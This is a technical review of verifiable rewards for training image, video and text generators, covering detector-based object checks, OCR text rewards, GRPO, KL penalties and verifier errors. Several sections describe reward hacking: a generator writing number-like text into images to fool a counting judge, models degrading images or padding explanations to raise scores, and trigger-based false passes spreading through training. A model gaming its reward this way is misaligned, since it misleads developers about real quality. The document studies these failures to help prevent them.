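# Verifiable rewards outside mathematics and code: rule checks, learned judges and physical consistency constraints compared

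## What it means to verify an output that has no single right answer

Reinforcement learning gives each of a model's outputs a numerical score, called the reward, and trains the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. For language models, the reward used to come mostly from a reward model, a second neural network that had learned from human judgements to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces this network with a program that checks whether the output is correct. Developers now apply the same idea to pictures, videos and free text, where it is much less clear what a program could establish.

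The term "verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training an open language model. For school arithmetic and harder mathematics problems, a program extracted the model's final answer and compared it with the answer key. The recipe also included instructions with checkable constraints, such as using a certain word at least three times, and each type of constraint had its own small checking function. An output that passed received a reward of 10, and any other output received 0. On the arithmetic problems, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.6%. A program can check code in a similar way, by running it against unit tests, which are prepared inputs with known correct results.

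*What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on this kind of training, lists three practical advantages of scoring with a program: it gives the same output the same score every time, takes almost no compute to run, and lets developers reason about what they are training the model to do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) goes further, arguing that a deterministic verifier leaves no flawed reward model to exploit, and that the only remaining failure is an incorrect solution that passes.

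Checkers often make errors, even in mathematics and code. They can accept an output that lacks the wanted property, which is a false pass, or reject one that has it, which is a false rejection. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of these errors. Rule-based checkers of mathematical answers seldom accept a wrong answer, but they reject many right ones, because a program that compares strings may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key. Unit tests tend to produce false passes instead. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, an automated attacker found a repair known to be wrong that passed the tests.

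Mathematics and coding tasks have two things that image generation lacks: an answer key or test suite, and output that a program can check against it. Suppose a user asks for three cups on a wooden table. Countless images would satisfy the request, so comparing a new image with any one of them would penalise good alternatives. The image is also just a grid of colour values, with nothing labelled "cup". A video of a falling ball has the same problem, since the ball may start anywhere and the camera may be placed anywhere. An essay has no final answer to extract, and its quality depends on the whole text. Most rewards for such outputs are therefore reference-free, meaning that they score the output by itself. Reference-based rewards, which compare the output with a given correct or recorded outcome, are possible only where such an outcome exists.

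### The three parts of a reward

A verifiable reward for an output with no single right answer has three parts. The target property is what the developer wants the output to have. The measurement step turns the output into quantities, and the rule step compares those quantities with the request.

| Output | Target property | Measurement step | Rule step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution to a mathematics problem | The problem is solved | A program finds the final answer in the text | Does it equal the answer key? |
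| Picture of three cups | Three cups are visible | An object detector draws labelled boxes | Are there three boxes labelled "cup"? |
| Picture of a shop sign | The sign carries the requested words | Text recognition returns a string of characters | How many characters differ from the request? |
| Video of a falling ball | The fall looks physically right | A network estimates motion between frames | Does the speed change at a constant rate? |

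The rule step in every row is simple arithmetic, which a computer carries out without mistakes, but the measurement step can introduce errors that the rule doesn't correct. If the detector mistakes a bowl for a cup, a picture of two cups and a bowl passes a check for three cups because the detector returns three cup boxes. Errors are more likely when a request has many parts. A detector that reads each object correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, reads all three objects in a scene correctly about 91% of the time, but all ten objects in a larger scene only about 74% of the time.

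Verifying a mathematics answer also involves a small measurement step, which is extracting the answer from the text. Gupta and Joshi report that the extraction method alone can shift scores on a mathematics benchmark by up to 10 points. Still, finding a number at the end of a text is far easier than finding cups in a photograph.

### A reward computed without error

A second gap is between the measured quantity and the target property, and it can remain even when the measurement is perfect. The extreme case is the compressibility reward that Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) used in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. Diffusion models generate an image by removing noise step by step. Black and colleagues fixed the resolution at 512 by 512 pixels, saved each image as a JPEG, and rewarded small files in one experiment and large files in another. They chose file size because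 captions rarely mention it, so a user cannot get a small file by prompting for one.

The compressibility reward has no false passes as a check on file size, and it uses no detector, judge or human votes. In VeRL-Omni's *Reward Interface*, the documentation of a software library for training image and video models, the compressibility function takes the image as its only argument, so the reward doesn't depend on the prompt. A grey rectangle scores higher than a picture of a horse, whatever the user requested, because it compresses better.

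The model rewarded for small files removed backgrounds and smoothed what remained. The model rewarded for large files added fine noise and sharp edges, which JPEG compresses badly, and Black and colleagues found that with enough training it lost all recognisable content. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) reports the same loss of content under a different training method. Whether a reward verifies an output therefore depends on the property being checked. A reward based on file size measures the size exactly but does not check whether the image shows a horse.

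A reward can be high while the quality it is meant to measure falls, even when the two are closely related. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a language model to explain the decisions of access-control policies, which allow or block an action based on ten features such as the user's role. The policies cover only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can compute exactly which features a decision depended on. In some runs, the researchers instead rewarded the model for citing features that were sufficient to determine the decision, as a long list nearly always is. At the end of training, this reward was 0.940, while the true score of the explanations had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One late explanation cited eight features when only three determined the decision. Training directly on the true score raised it to 0.871 on average, so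 the model was capable of better explanations.

### The dispute over the word "verifiable"

Researchers who work on images and video disagree about which rewards count as verifiable. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which adapts a reinforcement learning method from language models to image generators, classifies rewards for object counts, object positions and the accuracy of rendered text as "verifiable", and a scorer trained on human choices between images as "model-based". *BLIP3o-NEXT* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two labels in the same way. Yet the counts come from an object detector, which is itself a trained model. VeRL-Omni's documentation instead calls compressibility "rule-based" and its reward for rendered text "model-based", because a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, reads the rendered text.

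Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, describe most visual rewards as "often non-verifiable imperfect proxies of human preferences", in contrast to rewards in mathematics and programming. They count detector-based rewards among these proxies. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, call a reward verifiable only if a program computes it directly from pixels with no learned component, which excludes even rewards that use a text recogniser. For video, Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, call their rewards for physical laws verifiable, although they compute them from the outputs of frozen networks, which do not change during training. They call these outputs "measurable proxies".

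Much of this disagreement is about what has to be exact. Liu and colleagues and Le and colleagues require only an exact rule step. Li and colleagues also require a measurement step that a person can read as code. Hong and colleagues start from the target property, which they take to be whether people would judge the image to be good, and hardly any visual reward qualifies as verifiable by that standard.

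The stricter definition of Li and colleagues has the advantage that anyone can read the program and work out in advance which images will pass, whereas a trained network's errors come to light only through testing. Determinism is not what separates the two, since a frozen detector can also return the same boxes for the same image every time. But hand-written thresholds for colour and shape can also be wrong, and the compressibility reward shows that a program with no learned part may have nothing to do with the request. A broad definition is more useful for comparing rewards. A verifiable reward is a training score computed by a check that should establish whether the output has the target property. How well the check does this has to be tested separately for each reward.

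### How training uses and misuses the score

The training method determines what an error in the reward does to the model. Many of the systems in this field use GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. For each prompt the model samples a group of G outputs, and the check gives them rewards r_1 to r_G. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each output:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

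Here "mean" is the group average and "std" is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two of eight images pass and get a reward of 1, while the other six fail and get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing image has an advantage of about 1.73, even if it passed by mistake, and each failing image has an advantage of about −0.58.

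If all eight images receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. When Arunkumar and colleagues rewarded only the right decision, not the explanation, nearly every output passed, so 137 of 150 training steps gave no learning signal.

DPO, or direct preference optimisation, works without a numerical reward during training. It takes pairs of outputs for the same prompt, one labelled better and one worse, and raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse one. People can supply the labels, or the developer can use a check to score several outputs beforehand and pair a high-scoring one with a low-scoring one. The check's errors then enter training through the labels. DPO also takes less compute than PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. In one comparison in *Tulu 3*, a DPO run took about 4 hours on one machine, while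 a PPO run took roughly 28 hours on two.

Developers often add a KL penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The training objective becomes the reward minus β times the divergence between the current model and its starting version, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is that the starting version already produces sensible outputs, so a model that stays close to it cannot go badly wrong. *Tulu 3* gives some support to this idea, since with a weaker penalty the model drifted further and its average score over a broad set of tests typically fell. But the penalty contains no information about the target property, so it slows good changes as well as bad ones.

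The penalty should limit reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving the target property, or while making it worse. Black and colleagues describe an early example with images. They prompted an image generator for pictures of a given number of animals, had a vision-language model describe each result, and rewarded similarity between the description and the prompt. The generator learned to write something like the number into the picture. One image had the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles, and the vision-language model treated the writing as the count. Some checks also have a degenerate solution, a trivial output that satisfies them perfectly. For example, if a reward depends only on whether successive video frames agree with one another, a motionless video gets the maximum reward.

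Researchers disagree about how much the KL penalty helps. Black and colleagues, citing earlier work on language models, thought it might achieve no more than stopping the training early, and they used the last version before the images deteriorated. Liu and colleagues hold that the penalty does more than early stopping but makes training take longer.

### Why accuracy on paper is not enough

Developers often defend a check by its agreement with human labels on a test set, but the share of passed outputs that are correct also depends on how many outputs are correct to begin with. Suppose a model produces correct outputs 3% of the time, and a check judges correct and wrong outputs alike with 95% accuracy. Among 1,000 outputs, the check passes on average 28.5 of the 30 correct ones and 48.5 of the 970 wrong ones, so only about 37% of the outputs it passes are correct. If half of the outputs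 were correct, the same check would pass 475 correct outputs and 25 wrong ones, and 95% of the outputs it passes would be correct.

The low starting rate is realistic for difficult prompts. The image generator that Li and colleagues trained solved 2.8% of their tasks before training. Suppose 3% of outputs are correct and a check passes 95% of the correct ones. For 95% of all passes to be correct, the check could pass only about one in 650 wrong outputs.

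A share of 37% does not by itself ruin the training. In the example, a correct output earns 0.95 on average and a wrong one 0.05, so correct outputs still earn more if the errors are random. Gupta and Joshi show that, in general, random errors multiply the learning signal by 1 − (rate of false passes) − (rate of false rejections), which is 0.9 here. In one experiment they report, a language model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.85% for clean rewards.

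The result is different when the errors have a common cause. Suppose that all 48.5 false passes are images with a number written into them, and that every such image passes. These images then receive a higher average reward than correct images, 1.0 against 0.95, and are already more common, at about 49 per 1,000 against 30, so training will tend to spread them. Egashira and colleagues, whose experiments Gupta and Joshi summarise, deliberately created this situation with arithmetic problems. When the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean checker. A trigger that worked only half the time did not spread.

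Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a check errs than on whether the model can find an error and trigger it repeatedly. Their evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The conclusion is plausible for images and video, and the turtle example is consistent with it, but it needs testing case by case.

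### Four questions for any reward

Assessing a reward starts with identifying what it measures, which may differ from what its name suggests. A score for physical realism, for example, may measure only whether speed changes evenly from frame to frame. The next step is to identify what does the measuring. It may be a few lines of code, a detector, a network trained on human votes or a general-purpose model with a written instruction, and this largely determines how well anyone can predict the errors.

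The third question is which wrong outputs the verifier accepts, and whether the model can learn to produce them. Testing the verifier on a fixed set of outputs can mislead, because training changes what the model produces. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

The last question is what evidence independent of the reward shows. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the training record cannot show whether the accepted outputs are correct. If the check assigns the same scores when every accepted output is correct as when some are wrong, the model trains in the same way and leaves the same record of samples, rewards and updates in both cases. No monitor that reads only this record can tell the two cases apart, and more scores from the same check do not help. The proof assumes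 that the check is fixed and never rejects a correct output, but the core of the argument does not depend on the second assumption. The missing information has to come from people who inspect a sample of the outputs, a measuring tool of a different design, or a setting where the truth is known, such as a simulator. Testing the trained model on new prompts with the same check does not provide it, since any error the model has learned to exploit will also raise the test score.

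## Object counts and positions checked by a detector

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) introduced a widely used check on object counts and positions as a benchmark for comparing image generators. Most automatic scores at the time gave a single number for a whole image or set of images, so developers could not tell from them whether a model had trouble with counting or with colours. GenEval checks these properties separately, object by object. In May 2025 Liu and colleagues turned the benchmark into a training reward.

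### How the program scores an image

A script generates the prompts by filling templates with random words, for example "a photo of four giraffes" or "a photo of a bench left of a bear". The program therefore has a list of the requested objects and doesn't need to parse the prompt. The benchmark contains 553 prompts in six categories: a single object, two objects, a count from two to four, a colour, a relative position, and colour attribution (two objects, each with a specified colour).

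The measurement step uses two networks. The first, an object detector called Mask2Former, returns a label, a confidence score, a box and a mask of the object's pixels for each object it finds. It was trained on COCO, a collection of labelled photographs that also supplies the object names in the prompts. The second, CLIP, scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The program determines an object's colour from CLIP's scores after cropping the image to the object's box and using the mask to blank the background.

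The rule step works only with these labels, boxes and colours. For position, it compares the coordinates of two boxes, with a margin between them and a limit on how far they may overlap. For counting, Liu and colleagues used the formula

r = 1 − |N_gen − N_ref| / N_ref

where N_ref is the requested number and N_gen is the number of objects that the detector found. If the prompt asks for three cups and the model draws four, the reward is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Two cups also earn 0.67, while six cups earn 0, as does a picture with no cups. On colour and position prompts, an image with the right number of objects earns part of the reward. It earns the rest if the colour or position is also right.

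The benchmark scores each image only as pass or fail, but partial credit is useful in training. Liu and colleagues sampled 24 images per prompt. If a model satisfies a difficult prompt 1% of the time, all 24 images will fail about 79% of the time, and with a pass-or-fail reward GRPO would then have no training signal. With partial credit, images that come closer to satisfying the prompt still score higher.

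Partial credit for near misses can reinforce wrong images. Suppose the prompt asks for three cups, and a group of four images shows three, four, two and six. The rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.67 and 0, which gives advantages of about 1.15, 0.23, 0.23 and −1.61. Training then makes the images with four and two cups slightly more likely, although they are wrong. This effect should fade as the model improves, because the group average will rise and near misses will score below it.

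### Results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator. It is a flow matching model, a relative of diffusion models, and normally turns a given sample of noise into one fixed image. GRPO needs random variation during generation, so they added noise at each step. They also chose more training prompts from the categories where the model was weak. Of every 17 prompts, seven were about position and five about counting, and none were for a single object. They kept test prompts out of the training set, along with versions that only swapped the order of the two objects.

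| GenEval category | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 98% | 100% |
| Two objects | 78% | 99% |
| Counting | 50% | 95% |
| Colours | 81% | 92% |
| Position | 24% | 99% |
| Colour attribution | 52% | 86% |
| Overall | 63% | 95% |

The model also improved on requests outside its training. In a separate run, Liu and colleagues trained on 60 kinds of object and tested on 20 others, and the overall score rose from 64% to 90%. A model trained to draw two to four objects drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. This improvement suggests that the model learned something general about number, though it still failed more than half of these prompts.

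All of these scores come from the same detector that gave the rewards. T2I-CompBench++ provides more independent evidence because it has different objects and relations and checks spatial relations with another detector, UniDet (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026, *DynEval*). The trained model's score for two-dimensional positions rose from 0.285 to 0.545 on this benchmark, so most of the improvement in placing objects is probably real. Its score for object counts rose less, from 0.593 to 0.675, and its score for textures, which the reward did not cover, fell slightly from 0.734 to 0.724.

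A GenEval score of 95% is no longer exceptional, though in 2025 it was well above the 84% of GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison by Liu and colleagues. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (Wang and Yu, 2025) reached 97% with the same base model. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) reports that the generator FLUX.2-Klein-9B scores 85.0% with one image per prompt and 96.4% when a vision-language model picks the best of 32. The paper calls the benchmark "substantially saturated", meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to separate good models.

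Image generators still differ on harder prompts. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a successor to GenEval, uses prompts that combine three to ten requirements, such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". Human raters found that the best of eight generators fully satisfied only 35.8% of these prompts. In 2026 Mun and colleagues reached 71.5% on an automatic score called Soft-TIFA, using a system that checks each image and then edits or replaces it.

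### The same score for sharp and damaged images

Liu and colleagues checked for side effects in two versions of the trained model, one with a KL penalty and one without, which both scored 95% on GenEval. The researchers used each version to generate images for DrawBench, a varied set of prompts unrelated to the training templates, and scored the images with five other networks.

| Score on DrawBench | What it estimates | Before training | Without KL penalty | With KL penalty |
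|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeQA | Freedom from distortion and damaged texture | 4.07 | 2.77 | 4.01 |
| Aesthetic Score | Visual appeal | 5.39 | 4.93 | 5.25 |
| ImageReward | Human preference | 0.87 | 0.44 | 1.03 |
| PickScore | Human preference | 22.34 | 21.16 | 22.37 |
| UnifiedReward | Human preference | 3.33 | 2.94 | 3.51 |

Without the penalty, every quality and preference score fell. DeQA, which responds to blur, artefacts and broken textures, fell the most. With the penalty, the two quality scores stayed close to their starting values and the three preference scores rose. The two models' GenEval scores were too similar to tell them apart, so a developer who watched only the reward would have had no reason to prefer the model trained with the penalty.

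These runs are evidence that the KL penalty does more than early stopping would. Stopping early would have given up part of the gain, whereas the run with the penalty kept all of it. Wang and Yu found a larger benefit. Both of their runs with the penalty reached 97%, compared with 95% and 94% without it, and they report that leaving it out led to marked degradation or collapse. The penalty does not fully prevent reward hacking, which Liu and colleagues still saw occasionally on certain prompts. The quality scores also come from trained networks, which can miss faults that a person would notice.

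The damage probably arises because a detector can recognise an object even in a poor image. Wang and Yu noticed that the random steps in the original method left visible noise in the images used to compute the reward, and they corrected the sampling to remove it. The correction raised the final result when a preference scorer supplied the reward, but with GenEval it only made training faster, and the final score stayed the same. The detector evidently returned usable boxes despite the noise, so a model loses little reward for producing noisy or distorted images.

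### How the detector drifted from human judgment

Ghosh and colleagues originally gave good evidence for their claim that *GenEval*, which uses a detector, has "strong human agreement". In their human study, the program agreed with annotators on 83% of images, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other on 88%. CLIPScore, which compares an image with its prompt as a whole, reached 80%. The program's lead over CLIPScore was much larger on counting prompts, at 22 percentage points. However, the study's images came from 2022 and 2023 generators and a collection of existing pictures.

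Kamath and colleagues repeated the test with eight generators released between 2022 and 2025. They collected one image per prompt from each generator, and a second set from six of them using longer, more detailed versions of the prompts, for a total of 7,742 images. Three people judged whether each image matched its prompt, and the majority decided the result. All three agreed on 85.1% of the images. The table gives the share of images judged correct with the original prompts.

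| Generator | GenEval's verdict | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8% | 75.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

GenEval scored the oldest model slightly higher than people did and all the others lower. The gap grew to 17.7 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the newest model, which ranked below Bagel on GenEval but first in people's ratings. With the longer prompts, people accepted 96.7% of Gemini's images, while 82.1% passed GenEval.

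These figures are differences between totals, so false passes and false rejections partly cancel, but they still set limits on both. For Gemini with the original prompts, GenEval wrongly rejected at least 17.7% of all images. People found only 6.9% of the images wrong, so false passes made up at most 6.9% of all images, and at least 90% of the passes were correct. GenEval's passes were therefore fairly trustworthy for this model, although its failures were not. These limits do not apply to a generator trained against the detector, because such training favours whatever the detector accepts. The generator that Liu and colleagues trained was not among the eight.

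The detector stayed the same between the two studies, but the images look less and less like COCO photographs. In COCO, a dining table usually appears from above, with chairs or people around it. When Bagel drew a dining table on its own, the detector labelled it a bench, so the program reported no dining table. For the prompt "toothbrush above a bus", Bagel placed the toothbrush correctly, but the detector labelled it a bird. Kamath and colleagues suggest that the detector relied on context, since toothbrushes in COCO tend to appear in bathrooms or in people's hands, and birds in the sky. Marjit and colleagues describe a similar weakness with artistic styles that are rare or absent in a detector's training data.

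Other errors arise even when the detector finds every object. If a suitcase stands under a table, their bounding boxes overlap heavily, so the position rule is likely to reject a correct image. Objects with holes can cause errors in the colour step, because the mask may include background visible through the gaps, and CLIP then classifies the colour of the object and background together.

False rejections penalise correct images during training. If a group contains a well-drawn table that the detector labels a bench, GRPO makes that image less likely and makes tables that resemble those in COCO more likely. Nobody has measured how much of the gain on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium came from this effect, but the human study allows a rough estimate. GenEval underrated two closely related models by 5.4 and 7.4 points. If it underrated Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by a similar amount, the true starting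 score was nearer 70% than 63%, and several points of the apparent gain may come from images that became easier to detect without becoming more correct.

### An audit of rejected images

Mun and colleagues built EPIC, a system that splits a prompt into separate requirements, checks each generated image against them, and edits or regenerates the image if something is missing. EPIC scored 90.0% on GenEval. The researchers then had GPT-5.5 check 227 of the outputs that GenEval had marked wrong, and it judged that 190 of them (83.7%) satisfied the prompt.

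GPT-5.5 overturned all 19 of the detector's rejections on prompts for one or two objects, 32 of 36 on position and 35 of 41 on counting. Rejections for colour were more often justified, but GPT-5.5 still overturned 29 of 41. In typical mistaken rejections, the detector missed a baseball bat or counted two apples where GPT-5.5 accepted three.

GPT-5.5 did the auditing, so the result depends on how well it counts objects and names colours. Its verdicts point in the same direction as those of the human annotators in the earlier study. GenEval's false rejection rate would be the share of all correct images that it rejects, which the 83.7% does not measure. Mun and colleagues audited only images that had failed, so their result does not measure false passes either. If the audit is right and false passes are rare, about 98% of EPIC's images were correct.

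A newer detector only partly solves the problem. EPIC counts objects at two confidence levels using SAM 3, a newer model that finds objects from a text description. It accepts a count only if both levels give the requested number, and records the result as uncertain if the requested number lies between the two counts. GPT-5.6 Sol audited a sample of these decisions and agreed with an estimated 87.5% of the counts that EPIC had accepted. EPIC had accepted only 76.1% of the counts that GPT-5.6 Sol marked correct. The sample contained just 60 counting decisions, so both figures are imprecise, but they suggest that even a cautious check with a recent detector passes some wrong counts, and a generator trained against it could learn to produce more of them.

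### What a pass leaves unchecked

A pass on a counting prompt means that the detector found the requested number of boxes with the right label. On other prompts, it also means that CLIP assigned the right colour or that the coordinates met the position rule. For an ordinary generator, a pass is good evidence that the requested objects are in the picture.

Passing a detector check is much weaker evidence that the objects are well formed. Kamath and colleagues asked their annotators about image quality separately from whether the image matched the prompt. In one example from their instructions, the prompt is "two dogs" and one of the dogs in the picture has two faces. The correct answers were that the image matches the prompt and that its quality is bad. GenEval has no separate question about quality, and a two-faced dog can still produce one box labelled "dog". Marjit and colleagues also consider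 detector-based checks poorly suited to assessing subtle distortions of objects and the realism of the whole image.

The rules also don't check how the objects fit together. Three cups still count as three if they float in the air, cast shadows in different directions or differ absurdly in size. This is partly deliberate, since prompts such as a toothbrush above a bus cannot lead to a realistic scene. But it also means the model isn't rewarded for keeping lighting, scale or support consistent when the prompt does allow a realistic picture.

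The reward also does not penalize unrequested content. The counting formula depends only on the number of requested objects, so a picture with the three requested cups earns the full reward even if it also shows a dog, a stray hand or garbled writing. The templates never mention a setting, style or action, so the reward does not measure whether the model still follows such instructions. In the runs by Liu and colleagues, only the KL penalty protected these unmeasured properties.

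## Rendered text checked by character recognition

When a user asks for a sign that reads "NO ENTRY", the prompt contains the exact string the picture should show. A program can therefore compare the result with something close to an answer key, which does not exist for a picture of three cups. First, a trained network performs optical character recognition (OCR): it finds the lettering in the image and returns it as a string. A rule then compares this transcript with the requested string by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other.

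Character recognition measures its target more directly than object detection does, because letters belong to a fixed set and are designed to be distinguishable, while cups vary widely in shape. A badly drawn cup can also pass if the detector gives it the right label, whereas an eight-character sign has to yield eight correct characters in the right order, which rarely happens by accident. Writing words into the picture defeated the counting reward in the turtle example, but here it is the task.

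### Two formulas for the same transcript

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts of the form "A sign that says", followed by the text in quotation marks. They used GPT-4o to produce 20,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts. Their reward is

r = max(1 − N_e / N_ref, 0)

where N_e is the edit distance and N_ref is the number of characters in the requested text. Suppose the prompt asks for "NO ENTRY" and the sign reads "NOW ENTRY". The texts differ by one insertion, and the target has eight characters including the space, so the reward is 1 − 1/8, or 0.875. The sign now invites people in. A harmless misspelling such as "NO ENTRI" also scores 0.875, because edit distance takes no account of meaning.

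As with object counts, near misses help a weak model learn and score below the group average once most images in a group are right. But if all the signs in a group read "NOW ENTRY", GRPO has no better image to reinforce and the error persists.

*Mage-Flow* (Microsoft Mage Team, 2026), a report on a family of image generators, describes a more tolerant formula. Each prompt comes with a list of target strings, which suits posters and street scenes with several pieces of text. The program splits the transcript into segments at line breaks and punctuation, then removes spaces from both segments and targets and converts them to lower case. A target that occurs anywhere inside a segment scores 1. Otherwise the program takes the smallest edit distance to any segment, caps it at the length of the target, and computes the score as before. The reward is the average over all targets. Because of the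 cap, one missing or garbled string in a list of four lowers the reward by at most 0.25.

The two formulas differ most on extra text. The table shows the scores when the request is "NO ENTRY".

| Transcript | Formula of Liu and colleagues | *Mage-Flow* formula |
|---|---|---|
| NO ENTRY | 1 | 1 |
| NOW ENTRY | 0.875 | 0.86 |
| ENTRY | 0.625 | 0.71 |
| NO ENTRY FEE | 0.5 | 1 |
| NO ENTRY NO ENTRY | 0 | 1 |

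Under the first formula, a sign that repeats the correct text scores no better than a blank one. A correct sign with a shop name in the background may also score 0, even if the user wouldn't mind it. The *Mage-Flow* formula avoids this, but it gives full credit to repeated text and to additions that change the meaning, such as "NO ENTRY FEE". Because it removes spaces, it also gives full credit to "NOWHERE" when the prompt asks for "NOW HERE". Correct signs can also lose credit. If the recogniser reports "NO" and "ENTRY" on separate lines, neither segment contains the whole target, so the score is 0.71 unless the prompt lists the two words as separate targets.

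Other formulas are designed to tolerate changes of layout but still penalise additions. *TextPecker* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pairs the words in the transcript with the requested words to minimise the total edit distance. Each unpaired word counts as a full error, and the program divides the total by the larger of the two word counts. "NO ENTRY FEE" scores 0.67 and the repeated sign 0.5, but the pairing ignores word order, so "ENTRY NO" would score 1. *VAR RL Done Right* (2026) instead rewards completeness and similarity and subtracts a separate penalty.

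### Gains and side effects

Training with the first formula raised text accuracy from 59% to 92% on the test prompts of Liu and colleagues. Accuracy here is the average reward, not the share of signs with the right text. A model that made two mistakes in every 25-character sign would also reach 92% without producing any correct signs.

The side effects were milder than with the object detector. Without a KL penalty, text accuracy reached 93% and DeQA, the score for distortion and damaged texture, fell from 4.07 to 3.66. The detector reward had brought it down to 2.77. With the penalty, DeQA stayed at 4.06 and all three preference scores rose slightly. The side effects may have been milder because a recogniser needs fairly clean strokes, so noise and distortion reduce the reward somewhat. Different training prompts could also explain the gap, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

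Li and colleagues trained the same base model on the text reward alone, as a baseline for their own method. They used a KL penalty and generated about 2.3 million images over 3,000 updates. On 1,018 held-out prompts, recognition accuracy rose from 0.476 to 0.962. Liu and colleagues measured a starting value of 0.59, so the two gains are not directly comparable. Li and colleagues also scored the model on measures that the reward did not cover.

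| Measure | What it estimates | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval 2 | Following prompts with several requirements | 0.237 | 0.225 |
| HPSv2.1 | Human preference | 0.300 | 0.290 |
| HPSv3 | Human preference | 7.689 | 7.601 |
| Aesthetic Score | Visual appeal | 5.517 | 5.477 |
| UnifiedReward | Human preference | 0.636 | 0.633 |
| GenEval | Objects, counts, colours and positions | 0.616 | 0.625 |
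| PickScore | Human preference | 0.841 | 0.844 |
| CLIPScore | Overall fit to the prompt | 0.956 | 0.960 |
| ImageReward | Human preference | 0.929 | 0.994 |

Most of these changes are too small to interpret with confidence. Li and colleagues give no error ranges for comparisons with the untrained model, and for most measures they used different random seeds before and after training. The GenEval 2 figures come from only 80 prompts. The fall in HPSv2.1 is better supported, because it comes from 3,200 prompts with the same seed setting for both models. Overall, the run shows a very large gain in recognised text and at most a slight loss on the other measures.

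None of these measures checks the lettering itself. Zhu and colleagues trained a vision-language model to mark malformed characters, using synthetic errors and generated images that people had annotated. They used it to assess images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before and after training with an ordinary recogniser, PP-OCRv5, as the reward. On 314 varied English prompts, the share of characters without a marked defect rose from 67.1% to 94.0%. The vision-language model played no part in the reward for that run, so much of the improvement in English lettering is probably real. The score for matching the requested words rose only from 0.265 to 0.462, well short of the results on simple signs.

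### Malformed characters that a recogniser accepts

Developers train recognisers to recover text despite blur, odd fonts and partly hidden letters, but a reward should respond to even a missing stroke. Zhu and colleagues describe two resulting errors, both of which can inflate the reward. A recogniser may use language patterns to read a malformed word as the likely one, or it may skip a region that is too blurred or distorted to read. If it skips a line of gibberish, for instance, the line is missing from the transcript, and even a formula that penalises extra text can't count it.

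*TextVerifier* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in Chinese. Human annotators examined 7,358 characters in 308 generated images and found 642 of them wrong. The researchers then rejected every character to which the recogniser PP-OCRv6 gave a confidence below 0.90. This caught 223 of the wrong characters and missed 419, or 65%. It also rejected 140 correct ones. Program and annotators agreed on 92% of all characters, only slightly more than the 91% that accepting every character would have given.

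An ordinary text reward uses only the transcript, not the confidence value. *TextRefine* (2026), a paper on editing product posters, adds the recogniser's probability for the intended character as a finer signal. Results from Chen and colleagues suggest that this signal is weak. PP-OCRv6 gave one clearly wrong character a confidence above 0.99, and even the best threshold, chosen using the test answers, caught 400 errors but raised 479 false alarms.

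General vision-language models did no better when the researchers asked them to find the 642 errors. GPT-5.6 Sol found 37, and Gemini 3.7 Flash found 347 but also rejected 1,122 correct characters. This is a problem for proposals such as *TextAlign* (2026), which replaces the transcript with a vision-language model's judgments of the whole image, the words and the individual letters.

Chen and colleagues argue that English is easier to check than Chinese because a wrong letter usually changes the recognised word, while a Chinese character with an extra stroke is still recognised as the intended one. The large English improvement that Zhu and colleagues found fits this argument. But recognisers also miss correct English text. In generated images, PP-OCRv5 recovered 72% of the well-formed English text and 92% of the Chinese, so false rejections may be the larger problem in English.

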